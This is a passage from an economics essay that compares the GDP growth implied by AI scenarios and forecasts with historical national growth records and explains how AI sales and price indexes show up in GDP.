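Together these leave GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. (The model solves for investment, wages and jobs together, and steps 5 and 6 split up the result afterwards.) The growth rate depends on how quickly that gap is widening. GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI, but with AI it grows by 5.4% in the twelve months to January 2030.

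The other two scenarios use the same steps with different inputs:

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
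| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The framework counts office, professional, management and sales jobs, which make up 62% of employment, as cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI is therefore involved in almost half of cognitive work by 2030.

The 15.4% is growth in the last and fastest year alone. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40%, or about 10% a year. From 2024 it averages about 7% a year. These three rates should be compared with historical records for one year, three and a half years and six years respectively. The paper gives growth as a change in logarithms, which is slightly lower than an ordinary percentage at high rates, so 15.4% is equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6%.

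### Which assumptions drive the result

Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from the first three inputs. Their product is 0.012 in the modest scenario and 0.24 in the extreme one, and both this product and the gain in GDP differ by a factor of 20. The starting values of these inputs come from data on how people used AI up to 2026. AI could affect about 14% of work by then, and people used it for about a tenth of that, so it was involved in 1.4% of all work. The values for 2030 are assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of work grows 21-fold in three and a half years, and GDP growth follows largely from that increase.

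GDP growth depends on how fast AI automates work as well as on how much it automates. Cunningham quotes two statements about GATE that seem to conflict. The first is that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and the second is that growth is 12% when AI has automated 40%. Both could be true of the same model with different settings, since an economy that automates a third of its tasks in three years grows much faster than one that takes fifteen. If a narrative specifies only that AI does half of all office work, it therefore implies a level of GDP but not a growth rate. Finding the rate also requires the date when AI did, say, a quarter of that work.

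Investment is the largest uncertainty the three scenarios share. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by about 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. They chose a fairly high value because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world pay for and builders can install within a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%. If investors supply any amount at the usual return, the gain rises to 43%. The speed at which wages adjust matters much less, with the gain ranging from 29% to 37%.

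The framework also leaves out forces that could change the result in either direction. It assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. AI speeds up research in the model, but physical tasks limit the speedup, and new ideas improve AI only through the assumed inputs. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario. Stronger feedback from research is the main reason some economists expect explosive growth, so a narrative in which AI improves itself could imply growth of more than 15% a year.

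In the other direction, the model has no way for job losses to cause a recession by reducing spending. This mechanism causes the slump in the fictional memo from CitriniResearch, which is otherwise similar to the model's extreme scenario. In the memo, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, and unemployment reaches 10.2%. In the extreme scenario, the share falls from 60% to 45%, and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Yet GDP shrinks in the memo and grows by 15% a year in the extreme scenario. Total labour income in the extreme scenario ends up almost the same as it would have been without AI, while the owners of capital receive 81% more. Whether GDP grows or shrinks depends on whether the owners spend or invest that money, because otherwise firms cannot sell the extra output. Mass unemployment in a story is therefore not evidence of either fast growth or a slump.

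In AI 2027, AI outperforms the best people at every cognitive task by December 2027, which puts the share of work AI can affect at the framework's maximum of 62%. AI 2027 doesn't give an overall figure for how often people use it. If they used it a fifth of the time, AI would be involved in 12% of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. With that scenario's other inputs, GDP would be 8% or 9% higher than without AI. If they used it 60% of the time, it would be involved in 37% of all work, more than in the extreme scenario. The productivity gain from superhuman AI would probably be larger than either scenario assumes, but the framework has no data from which to estimate it. Superhuman AI is therefore compatible with GDP growth from around 5% to well over 15% a year, depending on how quickly people adopt it.

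Ordinary people's expectations vary almost as much. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%.

### Recording vague wording

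Many narratives describe the economy only with a phrase such as "the economy booms". It is safer to record the exact words, with their date and place, and to enter a bound only where the words or another part of the story support one. A reader who substitutes a plausible number, say 15%, and finds no precedent for it has tested their own guess rather than the story.

| Wording | Entry for annual real GDP growth | Basis |
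|---|---|---|
| "the economy booms" (US) | 4% or more | the fastest year of the dot-com boom was 4.7%, in 1999 |
| "unprecedented economic growth" | above the record for that place and period | the meaning of the word |
| "GDP is ballooning" | blank, direction up | no comparison or number |
| "stratospheric" growth in 2028 | 4% or more, up to about 200% | at least a boom; at most the peak that *AI 2027* gives elsewhere |
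| two quarters of falling real GDP | below zero | the definition |

Semafor writes that *AI 2040: Plan A* would allow "unprecedented economic growth." The phrase implies a clear lower bound on growth, but that bound depends on whose record the writer had in mind. It is far lower for the United States alone than for the fastest-growing countries in history.

The range entered for "stratospheric" is so wide that it is almost useless for a comparison, but it accurately reflects how vague the word is. The framework can narrow the range if the story also gives the share of work AI does and how quickly that share has grown. Share prices should not be used to fill in missing output figures. In the race ending, the Dow Jones index passes one million in 2029, but share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many future years and on how much they will pay for those profits, so prices can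 multiply while output barely grows.

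## The fastest economic growth countries have recorded

The record for national growth depends on how long the growth lasted and what caused it. A country's output can double within a year when it starts pumping oil or a war ends, but the countries that industrialised fastest averaged only around 10% growth a year over a decade or two. Each row of the table gives the fastest well-documented average annual growth in real GDP for one cause or group.

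| Cause or group | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Equatorial Guinea, 95% to 150% | Equatorial Guinea, 40% to 50% | Equatorial Guinea, 30% to 39% | Equatorial Guinea, 15% or more |
| Recovery from war | Libya, 123% | Bosnia, 31% | Bosnia, 17% | |
| War production | US, 19% | US, 14% | US, 10% | US, 5% |
| Catch-up growth | South Korea, 15% | Singapore, 13% | Taiwan, 12% | Taiwan, 10% |
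| Frontier growth after 1945 | US, 9% | US, 6% | US, 5% | US, 4% |
| The whole world | 6.5% | 5% to 6% | about 5% | about 5% |

The American rates are calculated from annual output in *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis series that starts in 1929. The series is available on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Most of the other national rates are calculated from the Penn World Table, an academic database of national accounts, or from World Bank figures. Equatorial Guinea's rates are given as ranges because those two sources disagree.

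### Oil

Equatorial Guinea, in Central Africa, had an economy of $3.7 billion (in 2021 dollars) in 1996, when its offshore oil production was just taking off. According to the Penn World Table series in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Equatorial Guinea*, output rose by 95% in 1997 and almost 14-fold between 1994 and 2004. The World Bank growth rates in Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* include 150% for 1997 and compound to a 28-fold rise over the same ten years. Two standard databases differ by a factor of two on the size of the biggest boom on record. When an economy switches to oil within a few years, its real GDP depends heavily on which year's prices statisticians use to weigh oil against other output, which may explain part of the gap.

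By either measure, Equatorial Guinea sustained roughly 30% growth a year, the threshold for explosive growth, for a decade. But it had only about half a million people and relied on foreign companies for rigs and engineers and on foreign customers to buy the oil. Output peaked in 2012 and had fallen 37% by 2023. More than half the population still lives in poverty, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025*.

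Guyana, which began producing oil in December 2019, has had a similar boom. Its real growth averaged 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest in the world, according to the IMF (2025). Growth was about 43% in 2020 and 20% in 2021, so the average over the five years was roughly 40% a year, equal to the lower estimate for Equatorial Guinea. In 2024 the oil sector grew by nearly 58% and the rest of the economy by just over 13%. *Guyana set to remain Caribbean’s fastest-growing economy* (Guyana's Department of Public Information, 2026) reports total growth of 43.8% that year, so oil must have made up about two thirds of the economy. Growth slowed to 19.3% in 2025.

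Oil is also common among less extreme cases. *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker, 2012) found 33 episodes between 1960 and 2010 in which a country's real GDP grew by an average of at least 10% a year for eight years or more. Natural resources drove or enabled 17 of them. Market reforms contributed to 13, recovery from conflict to nine, and foreign aid or money sent home by migrants to nine. The categories overlap. Sierra Leone, for example, had diamonds, received aid and was recovering from a war.

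Werker compared these episodes with 148 in which growth averaged 6% to 7% a year. Income from natural resources made up 24% of GDP in the faster group and 7.5% in the slower one. A barrel of oil adds its market value to GDP even if nothing else in the country changes. The faster growers also had weaker legal rights and higher costs for starting a business, so double-digit growth is not a sign of an unusually well-run economy. Their populations grew by 2.8% a year on average, so growth of 10% was only about 7% per person.

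### Wars and recoveries

The highest growth rates after wars mostly reflect how far output fell during them. Libya's civil war in 2011 shut down its oil exports, and output fell by 62%, according to World Bank data published later that decade. Returning to the previous level would have taken growth of 163%. Output rose by 123% in 2012, one of the highest growth rates on record, but was still about 15% lower than in 2010. Later revisions made both the fall and the rebound smaller.

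Bosnia's economy grew by 89% in 1996, the first full year after its war, according to a World Bank table that the GitHub user bumbeishvili reposted. Its growth averaged 31% a year from 1994 to 1999, but only 5% over the next five years. Recoveries in countries such as Liberia, where war badly disrupted record-keeping, may have been faster still. Economies can also grow quickly as they recover from peacetime losses. Macao's grew by 80.5% in 2023, the highest rate in the CIA's *Country Comparisons*, as visitors returned to its casinos after the pandemic.

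Germany and Japan after 1945 are the main examples of rapid postwar recovery among large economies. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that German output in 1946 was about a third of its 1944 level. It then grew by roughly 15% a year for five years, but in 1951 it was still about a third below the wartime peak. Japan's output halved in 1945 and regained its wartime peak in about 1953. Rebuilding is faster than building from scratch because much survives a war, including workers' skills, company organisation and knowledge of how to make things. A country can often restart an idle factory by repairing a railway line or supplying coal.

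The United States during the Second World War is a more useful precedent because it was already the world's largest economy and a technological leader. Its real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, or 64% over the three years. However, much of that growth came from putting idle people and machines to work. Output in 1938 was only 2% higher than in 1929, and about one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940. The ten years of fastest growth, 1933 to 1943, started at the bottom of the Great Depression, when output was 26% below its 1929 level. From the 1929 peak to the 1944 peak, growth averaged only 5.1% a year.

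American output fell by 12% in 1946, as the government stopped buying weapons, and did not pass its 1944 level until 1951. The real value of wartime output is also uncertain, because the government was the only buyer of tanks and bombers and controlled many of the prices that statisticians would normally use to compare them with civilian goods.

Ireland's growth of about 25% in 2015 came largely from accounting. Multinational companies moved intellectual property, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries. Irish GDP then included the income from that property and the sales of some goods that contractors made abroad for those subsidiaries. Employment in Ireland rose by only about 3%. Ireland's statistics office later introduced a modified measure of national income that removes much of this distortion. AI companies' most valuable assets are also intellectual property, so a high growth rate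 for one country in an AI narrative might reflect where a company books its profits.

### Catch-up growth

The fastest long periods of growth without a resource boom were in East Asia. The table uses yearly output data from the Penn World Table, which FRED publishes in *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Singapore* and in matching series for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China. It shows each economy's highest average growth over three lengths of time, its size when its best five years began, and its growth in the decade after its best ten years, except that China's five-year figure leaves out growth of 9.7% a year from 1961 to 1966 because more than half of that growth made up for a fall in output over the previous three years. Sizes are in 2017 dollars for Singapore and China and in 2021 dollars for the others.

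| Economy | Size at start | Best 5 years | Best 10 years | Best 25 years | Following decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $14bn | 13.3% (1967–72) | 11.3% (1964–74) | 9.1% (1965–90) | 8.1% |
| Taiwan | $47bn | 12.2% (1968–73) | 11.6% (1963–73) | 10.0% (1962–87) | 8.5% |
| South Korea | $119bn | 11.6% (1972–77) | 11.0% (1968–78) | 9.8% (1967–92) | 9.1% |
| Japan | $1.0tn | 11.1% (1965–70) | 10.4% (1959–69) | 8.3% (1950–75) | 5.2% |
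| China | $7.0tn | 9.5% (2002–07) | 8.9% (2001–11) | 7.3% (1990–2015) | 4.1% (to 2019) |

In the five-year column, larger economies always grew more slowly. This pattern depends on which figures are used for China, so it may not show that size itself holds growth back. China's official growth from 2002 to 2007 averaged nearly 12% a year, which would put it ahead of Japan and about level with South Korea. The Penn World Table adjusts the official figures downward because many economists think they overstate growth. According to the Penn World Table, China's output grew almost tenfold from 1977 to 2010, while growth of 10% a year, close to the official rate, would have multiplied it by 23.

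Japan's 25-year average of 8.3% a year includes some recovery from the war. Over the 25 years from 1953, when output was back at about its wartime peak, growth averaged 7.7% a year.

The Commission on Growth and Development's *Growth Report* (2008), the best-known study of sustained fast growth, found that 13 economies had grown by an average of at least 7% a year for 25 years or longer since 1950. At that rate, output multiplies by 5.4 in 25 years. The Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) lists the 13 as Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand.

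The commission identified five things these economies had in common. They made full use of the world economy, kept their own economies stable, saved and invested a large share of their income, let markets allocate resources, and had capable governments. The Bretton Woods Project objected that the commission equated a rise in GDP with good growth. Another weakness is that the commission selected only successes. To tell whether the five characteristics cause fast growth, it would need to know how many countries had them and grew slowly.

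Which countries make the list also depends on the data. In the Penn World Table, China's best 25-year period ending by 2007 averaged 6.98% growth a year, so China would have narrowly missed the list. Equatorial Guinea, which is not on the list, would have qualified easily, with growth of about 14% a year from 1980 to 2005. Werker's list also depends on the data. South Korea was missing from it in 2012, but current figures show that the country grew more than 10% a year for a decade.

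More countries have grown by 10% a year for eight years (Werker's 33) than by 7% a year for 25 years (the commission's 13). Only eight countries are on both lists. Some of the rest of Werker's countries started growing too recently to have completed 25 years by 2008, but others, such as Gabon and Nigeria, boomed in the 1960s and 1970s and did not sustain that growth.

Catch-up growth can last so long because a poor country has a large gap to close and can see how richer countries closed it. An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes income growth to investment, technology and a rising share of people in productive work. The rising share matters most early on, when farms have more workers than they need. In China, 13 million people a year were moving to cities.

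Growth slows as a poorer country catches up with richer ones. By Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two thirds in 1973. Its GDP grew by 9.0% a year over that period and by 3.5% a year over the following decade.

This makes catch-up growth an imperfect match for AI narratives, most of which are about the United States or the world. The United States has no richer economy to copy, so its fast growth would have to come from technology that does not exist yet. But a new AI system could spread faster than earlier technologies, because a company can copy software in seconds, while South Korea had to build steelworks and train people to run them. Catch-up growth most closely resembles AI-driven growth in its effect on labour. AI systems that do useful work would add to the effective workforce, much as farm workers did when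 they moved into factories, although the farm workers had to leave other jobs to do so.

### How soon fast growth fades

Fast growth in one decade only weakly predicts fast growth in the next. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) found that the correlation between countries' growth per person in consecutive decades was only about 0.2 to 0.4. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If average growth is 2% a year and about 30% of a country's lead over the average carries over to the next decade, a country that grew by 8% a year can expect to grow by 3.8% a year in the next.

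They also examined episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. Half of these episodes lasted nine years or less, and they typically ended with a sudden drop to around the world average of 2%. China's episode, which began in 1977, was already the longest in their data. Such drops explain much of the change in a country's growth from one decade to the next, so a forecast that lowers growth by a fraction of a percentage point each year may predict average growth correctly but miss a sudden drop.

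The East Asian economies in the table slowed more gently after their best decade. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea still grew more than 8% a year over the next ten years, while growth fell from at least 30% a year to 4.8% in Equatorial Guinea and from 10.3% to 2.2% in the United States. Growth nearly always slows after a country's best decade, because that decade was picked for being the fastest. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea are in the table because their growth lasted, so they are weak evidence of what a typical fast-growing country should expect.

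Pritchett and Summers argued against forecasts that China and India would keep up their recent pace. NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper, cites an OECD forecast that income per person would grow by 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India from 2011 to 2030. China's official GDP growth averaged about 7% a year from 2011 to 2019, or roughly 6.5% per person, almost exactly what the OECD expected. But in the Penn World Table, total growth averaged only 4.1% a year, less than half the rate of the previous decade and much closer to what Pritchett and Summers expected.

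### The frontier and the whole world

The United States has been the main frontier economy since 1945, and its growth records are much lower than those of countries catching up. Its fastest year was 1950, when real GDP grew by 8.7%. The economy was recovering from a mild recession, and the Korean War began that summer. The fastest year since 1960 was 1984, at 7.2%. Growth averaged 5.9% a year over the fastest five-year period (1961 to 1966), 4.9% over the fastest ten-year period (1958 to 1968) and 4.0% over the fastest 25-year period (1949 to 1974).

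New general-purpose technologies have not so far raised growth above these records. From 1995 to 2000, as the internet spread and companies spent heavily on computers, US growth averaged 4.3% a year, well below the rate of the early 1960s. Yearly growth from 1930 to 2025, a period that includes the Depression and World War II, averaged 3.3% and ranged from −12.9% to 18.9%, according to DBnomics' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*.

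The world economy grew 6.5% at market exchange rates in 2021, its fastest recent year, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. That was largely a rebound from a 3.0% fall in 2020, and growth averaged 1.6% over the two years. In the best years of the 1960s and early 1970s, growth reached about the same rate without a slump beforehand. Maddison estimated that the world economy grew 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, when Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding and catching up at the same time.

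World growth is lower than the national records because it is an average weighted by size, and countries rarely boom together. Guyana's growth of 43.8% in 2024 added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth. Machines, workers and customers from abroad also helped the fastest-growing countries, but the world as a whole has no outside economy to supply them. A scenario of 10% annual growth is therefore further from precedent for the world than for a single country.

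### Sectors within a large economy

Individual industries have grown much faster than the large economies around them. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who worked for the US War Production Board, estimated that US output of military equipment for combat had risen from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $4.5 billion in 1941, $20 billion in 1942 and $38 billion in 1943, in 1944 prices. Output grew 25-fold in those three years, nearly tripling each year on average. Growth slowed to about 11% in 1944, when output reached $42 billion.

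By that time, these munitions made up nearly a fifth of American GDP. They contributed most to growth in 1942, when munitions output rose by $15.5 billion in an economy of roughly $150 billion at the same prices. That increase accounted for about 10 percentage points of the year's 18.9% growth. Some of the gain came at the expense of other industries, since the government had stopped civilian car production.

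The American computer industry of the late 1990s grew more slowly and had far less effect on GDP. Its real output rose by around 40% a year, but computers made up only about 1% of GDP, so they added roughly 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Much of the increase came from better computers rather than more of them. Statisticians adjust for quality, so a machine with a faster processor counts as more output even if it sells for the same price. Each year, quality-adjusted computer prices fell by more than a fifth, while spending on computers grew by only about 10%.

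## Comparing implied GDP growth with the national record

The fairest precedent for a U.S. scenario is the fastest growth the United States has achieved since 1945 over the same length of time. For a worldwide scenario, it is the world's fastest growth. The table below makes this comparison for most of the growth rates calculated earlier and adds some from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The "transformative" and "singularity" rows are that paper's own scenarios for 2030. The paper also cites Elon Musk's May 2026 forecast that the economy would probably double in five or maybe six years.

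The ratio is the precedent's doubling time divided by the narrative's. At 5.9% a year, the best five-year rate for the US since 1945, output doubles in 12.1 years, so a narrative in which output doubles in five years has a ratio of 2.4. If a narrative doesn't specify the place or the duration, the table uses the interpretation that is easiest for the historical record to match. Wachter and Wachter and Goldman Sachs give only the growth that AI adds, so the table adds 2% a year of ordinary growth to their figures. The last column shows the slowest record that is at least as fast as the narrative: the frontier record, the catch-up record of the East Asian economies, or neither.

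| Narrative or forecast | Growth a year | Duration | Economy | Nearest precedent | Ratio | Within which record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CitriniResearch, early boom | 1.9% to 4.9% | 1 year | US, $33tn | US 1950, 8.7% | 0.2 to 0.6 | frontier |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 10 years | US | US 1958–68, 4.9% | 0.7 | frontier |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.5% | 1 year | US | US 1950, 8.7% | 0.6 | frontier |
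| "Transformative" scenario | 4.7% | 7 years | US | US 1961–66, 5.9% | 0.8 | frontier |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 7% | 6 years | US | US 1961–66, 5.9% | 1.2 | catch-up |
| "Singularity" scenario | 8.9% | 7 years | US | US 1961–66, 5.9% | 1.5 | catch-up |
| Musk, doubling in six years | 12.2% | 6 years | US | US 1961–66, 5.9% | 2.0 | catch-up |
| Musk, doubling in five years | 14.9% | 5 years | US | US 1961–66, 5.9% | 2.4 | neither |
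| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, last year only | 16.6% | 1 year | US | US 1950, 8.7% | 1.8 | neither |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 1 year or more | simulated | US 1950, 8.7% | 2.0 | neither |
| GATE | 30% | 1 year or more | world, $120tn | world 2021, 6.5% | 4.2 | neither |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | up to 100% | 1 year or more | not stated | US 1950, 8.7% | 8.3 | neither |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 110% to 200% | 1 year or more | world | world 2021, 6.5% | 12 to 17 | neither |

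The catch-up group is the hardest to judge because countries have grown at these rates, but their economies were very different. Musk's six-year version belongs in this group only because Singapore grew that fast, when its economy was tiny. Neither Japan nor China grew that fast for even five years.

A scenario's group can depend on the number of years over which growth is measured. Over six years, growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is only a little above the American record, but growth in its last year is faster than South Korea's best year of catch-up growth (15%). The United States grew faster than that in 1942, during the war.

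Annual GDP growth has exceeded 100% in Libya after its civil war and, by some figures, in Equatorial Guinea during its oil boom. The AI narratives involve neither oil nor recovery from a war, so these cases show little except that national accounts can record such growth.

Comparing a global forecast with national growth records can also make the forecast look less extreme than it is. Cunningham quotes a description of GATE that puts growth of 12% on par with the East Asian peaks. Those peaks were in single countries, whereas GATE's figure is for the whole world, which has never grown by much more than 6.5% in a year.

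### Fifteen per cent a year for five years

Musk's faster version is the simplest case to work through, since 15% growth doubles an economy in almost exactly five years. Starting from American GDP of about $33 trillion, at constant prices:

| Year | GDP at 15% growth | Added during the year | GDP at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $33.0tn | | $33.0tn |
| 1 | $38.0tn | $5.0tn | $33.7tn |
| 2 | $43.6tn | $5.7tn | $34.3tn |
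| 3 | $50.2tn | $6.5tn | $35.0tn |
| 4 | $57.7tn | $7.5tn | $35.7tn |
| 5 | $66.4tn | $8.7tn | $36.4tn |

The scenario's first year adds more output than Japan produces in a year, and over five years output rises by 101%. American output grew by 33% in its best five years since 1945, while output in China, Japan and Singapore grew by 57%, 69% and 87% in their best five-year periods. The closest match is a five-year period around the Second World War, when American output rose by 92%. But that growth drew on idle workers, and *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) describes an economy that was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment when the AI boom reached it.

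The extra output would therefore have to come from higher output per hour or from AI systems that act as additional workers. If total hours worked stayed the same, output per hour would have to grow by 15% a year. It grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

Wachter and Wachter interpret Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers who each add $175,000 a year, the average for cognitive work, or $52 trillion in total. In the 15% scenario, GDP in year five is $30 trillion higher than with ordinary growth, which would take about 170 million such workers, roughly one for every American who now has a job. This assumes that the last AI worker adds as much as the first. If the number of lawyers suddenly doubled, for example, each would probably add less.

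The scenario does not require AI revenue to grow faster than it has recently. If AI companies charged a fifth of the value they added, their American sales in year five would be $6 trillion, 30 times what the world was spending on generative AI in August 2026. Sales that doubled every year would reach that level in about five years.

### What AI sales add to GDP

That calculation had to assume a link between sales and output, because $200 billion of AI sales does not add $200 billion to GDP. The effect depends first on who buys. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank of Italy, describes two cases. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription is final consumption and counts directly towards GDP. Sales to the government and to customers abroad also count directly, as does computing power that a lab rents to train a model, if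 the lab records it as research. A subscription that a company buys for its staff is an intermediate input, which statisticians subtract from the company's own output.

Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 a year on AI. If nothing else changes, the AI company's value added rises by $100,000, the law firm's falls by $100,000, and GDP stays the same. If the firm also dismisses an assistant who earned $100,000, its profit recovers, but GDP doesn't change until the assistant finds other work. If the firm instead keeps everyone and takes on $150,000 of extra cases, GDP rises by $150,000, which is more than the AI company earned.

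Nobody has data on how AI sales divide between these two routes. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed in January 2026 that a large share went to final users, because few ordinary businesses had adopted AI. That assumption has become less plausible, since much of the growth in 2026 came from companies buying Anthropic's models.

Even consumer sales do not raise GDP if people pay for them by spending less on something else. When few workers are idle, GDP rises only if the economy can produce more.

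Sales can also understate what AI is worth. Someone who would have paid $50 for a $20 subscription gains $30 that GDP leaves out, and people who use a free version add nothing to consumer spending. ChatGPT had about 480 million free users in the spring of 2025. If each valued the service at an illustrative $5 a month, the total would be $29 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's revenue for 2025. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) think the benefits to consumers are probably substantially larger than recorded revenue, as with many other digital services.

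Brookings' *Counting AI* notes that GDP omits the value of AI features that software companies add to existing products without raising the price. It also notes that when a firm builds its own AI tools and reorganises work around them, productivity appears to fall before it rises, because accountants usually record the spending as a running cost instead of an investment. But GDP also omits some of AI's harms, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks and losses to writers and artists whose work AI companies used for training.

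### When a revenue trend becomes a claim about GDP

The gap between sales and GDP matters less as sales become very large. In the extrapolation that You and Bye call very naive, AI revenue triples every year and reaches the size of the world economy in about six years. Starting from $200 billion in August 2026 and a world economy of $120 trillion:

| August | AI revenue | Rise over the year, as a share of today's world GDP |
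|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.6tn | 0.3% |
| 2028 | $1.8tn | 1% |
| 2029 | $5.4tn | 3% |
| 2030 | $16tn | 9% |
| 2031 | $49tn | 27% |
| 2032 | $146tn | 81% |

Until 2029 the trend fits with ordinary economic growth, because customers could pay for AI by cutting other spending. In the year to August 2030, AI revenue on this trend rises by 9% of today's world GDP, which is more than world output has ever grown in a year. From then on, either the world economy grows faster than ever before or AI companies take in money that now goes to others, mainly as wages. If wages are about half of world output, or $60 trillion, AI revenue in 2031 would equal four fifths of that amount. The following year's increase could not come from wages, so the trend would have to slow or the world economy would have to grow enormously.

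The starting point hardly affects when AI revenue would equal the current size of the world economy. The figure of one-thousandth of the world economy from You and Bye is closer to the $105 billion run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic than to the $200 billion market, which is about one six-hundredth. If revenue tripled every year, it would take 6.4 years from $105 billion and 5.8 years from $200 billion. The slowdown in the autumn of 2026 doesn't change the date much either. At the pace of those months, a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 a year, it would take six to seven years from $200 billion.

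You and Bye point out that on the same trend, the top labs' revenue would match that of the largest technology companies within one or two years, and the annual growth of the world economy in less than four. A story that extends the revenue trend to 2029 or beyond therefore needs to include what happens to GDP and wages, even if its author only meant to describe a company.

### How price indexes treat cheap AI

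Revenue is in current dollars, while the growth records are adjusted for inflation, so the comparison also depends on how statisticians measure AI prices. They adjust computer prices for quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that the American price index for computers fell by three quarters from 2005 to 2018 because a machine with 2005 features became that much cheaper.

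Statisticians construct such an index in two main ways. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month. If a new AI model is twice as capable as the old one and sells at the same price, the index does not change, because the old model's price is unchanged and the new one has no earlier price to compare with. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, so it would fall, because the same price now buys more capability.

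In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied both methods to 21,024 posted prices of text and code models, using benchmark scores to measure quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell by about 7% a year on the matched-model index and about 40% on the hedonic one. Korinek and McKelvey found a fall of 94% a year, but they followed only the cheapest model at each level of performance. Zhu included all prices on offer, even those of models that another seller had already undercut.

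The effect on GDP growth follows from a simple approximation, which works when statisticians update the weights often:

contribution to GDP growth ≈ average share of spending × ln(real growth factor)

Suppose American consumers triple their spending on AI in a year, from $100 billion to $300 billion, or from 0.3% to 0.9% of GDP. The average share is then 0.55%, and the three price measures give:

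| Price measure | Fall in AI prices | Real growth factor of AI output | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 7% | 3.2 | 0.6 points |
| Hedonic index | 40% | 5.0 | 0.9 points |
| Cheapest model at each level | 94% | 48 | 2.1 points |

The same purchases could therefore add 0.6 or 2.1 percentage points to growth. According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the consumer price index with matched models, without hedonic adjustment, so official growth figures are likely to be at the low end.

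If businesses buy the AI instead, the choice of price index does not directly affect total GDP, because a lower price raises the real output of the AI companies and the real inputs of their customers by the same amount. The gain appears in GDP only when the customers' own products improve, become cheaper or increase in number. Korinek and McKelvey treat AI as a separate economy, in which nominal output grew by about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025 and real output by about 2,600%. They calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed into final products. They present this as an upper bound and do not claim that current measurement errors are large enough to change the headline figures much.

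AI companies may have trained on benchmark questions, which would make new models look better than they are. When Zhu left out six suspect benchmarks, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated effect of rising capability on prices roughly halved under two of the three statistical methods. Newer models also tend to write longer answers, and Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen.

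Official figures can even record a product improvement as inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If the price of a subscription rises by 20% when it gains an AI assistant, and the price index treats it as the same product, none of the increase counts as real growth.

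A scenario in which AI becomes almost free could thus combine huge benefits with modest official growth. The historical records probably understate past growth as well, though it is hard to know by how much. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that American statisticians overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

### American growth in 2026

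Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth over the four quarters through the third was slower, partly because the rate was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Even if the first quarter of 2026 had been as strong as the third, growth over that period would have been about 2.7%. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports a 2.9% estimate for the fourth quarter, based on partial data.

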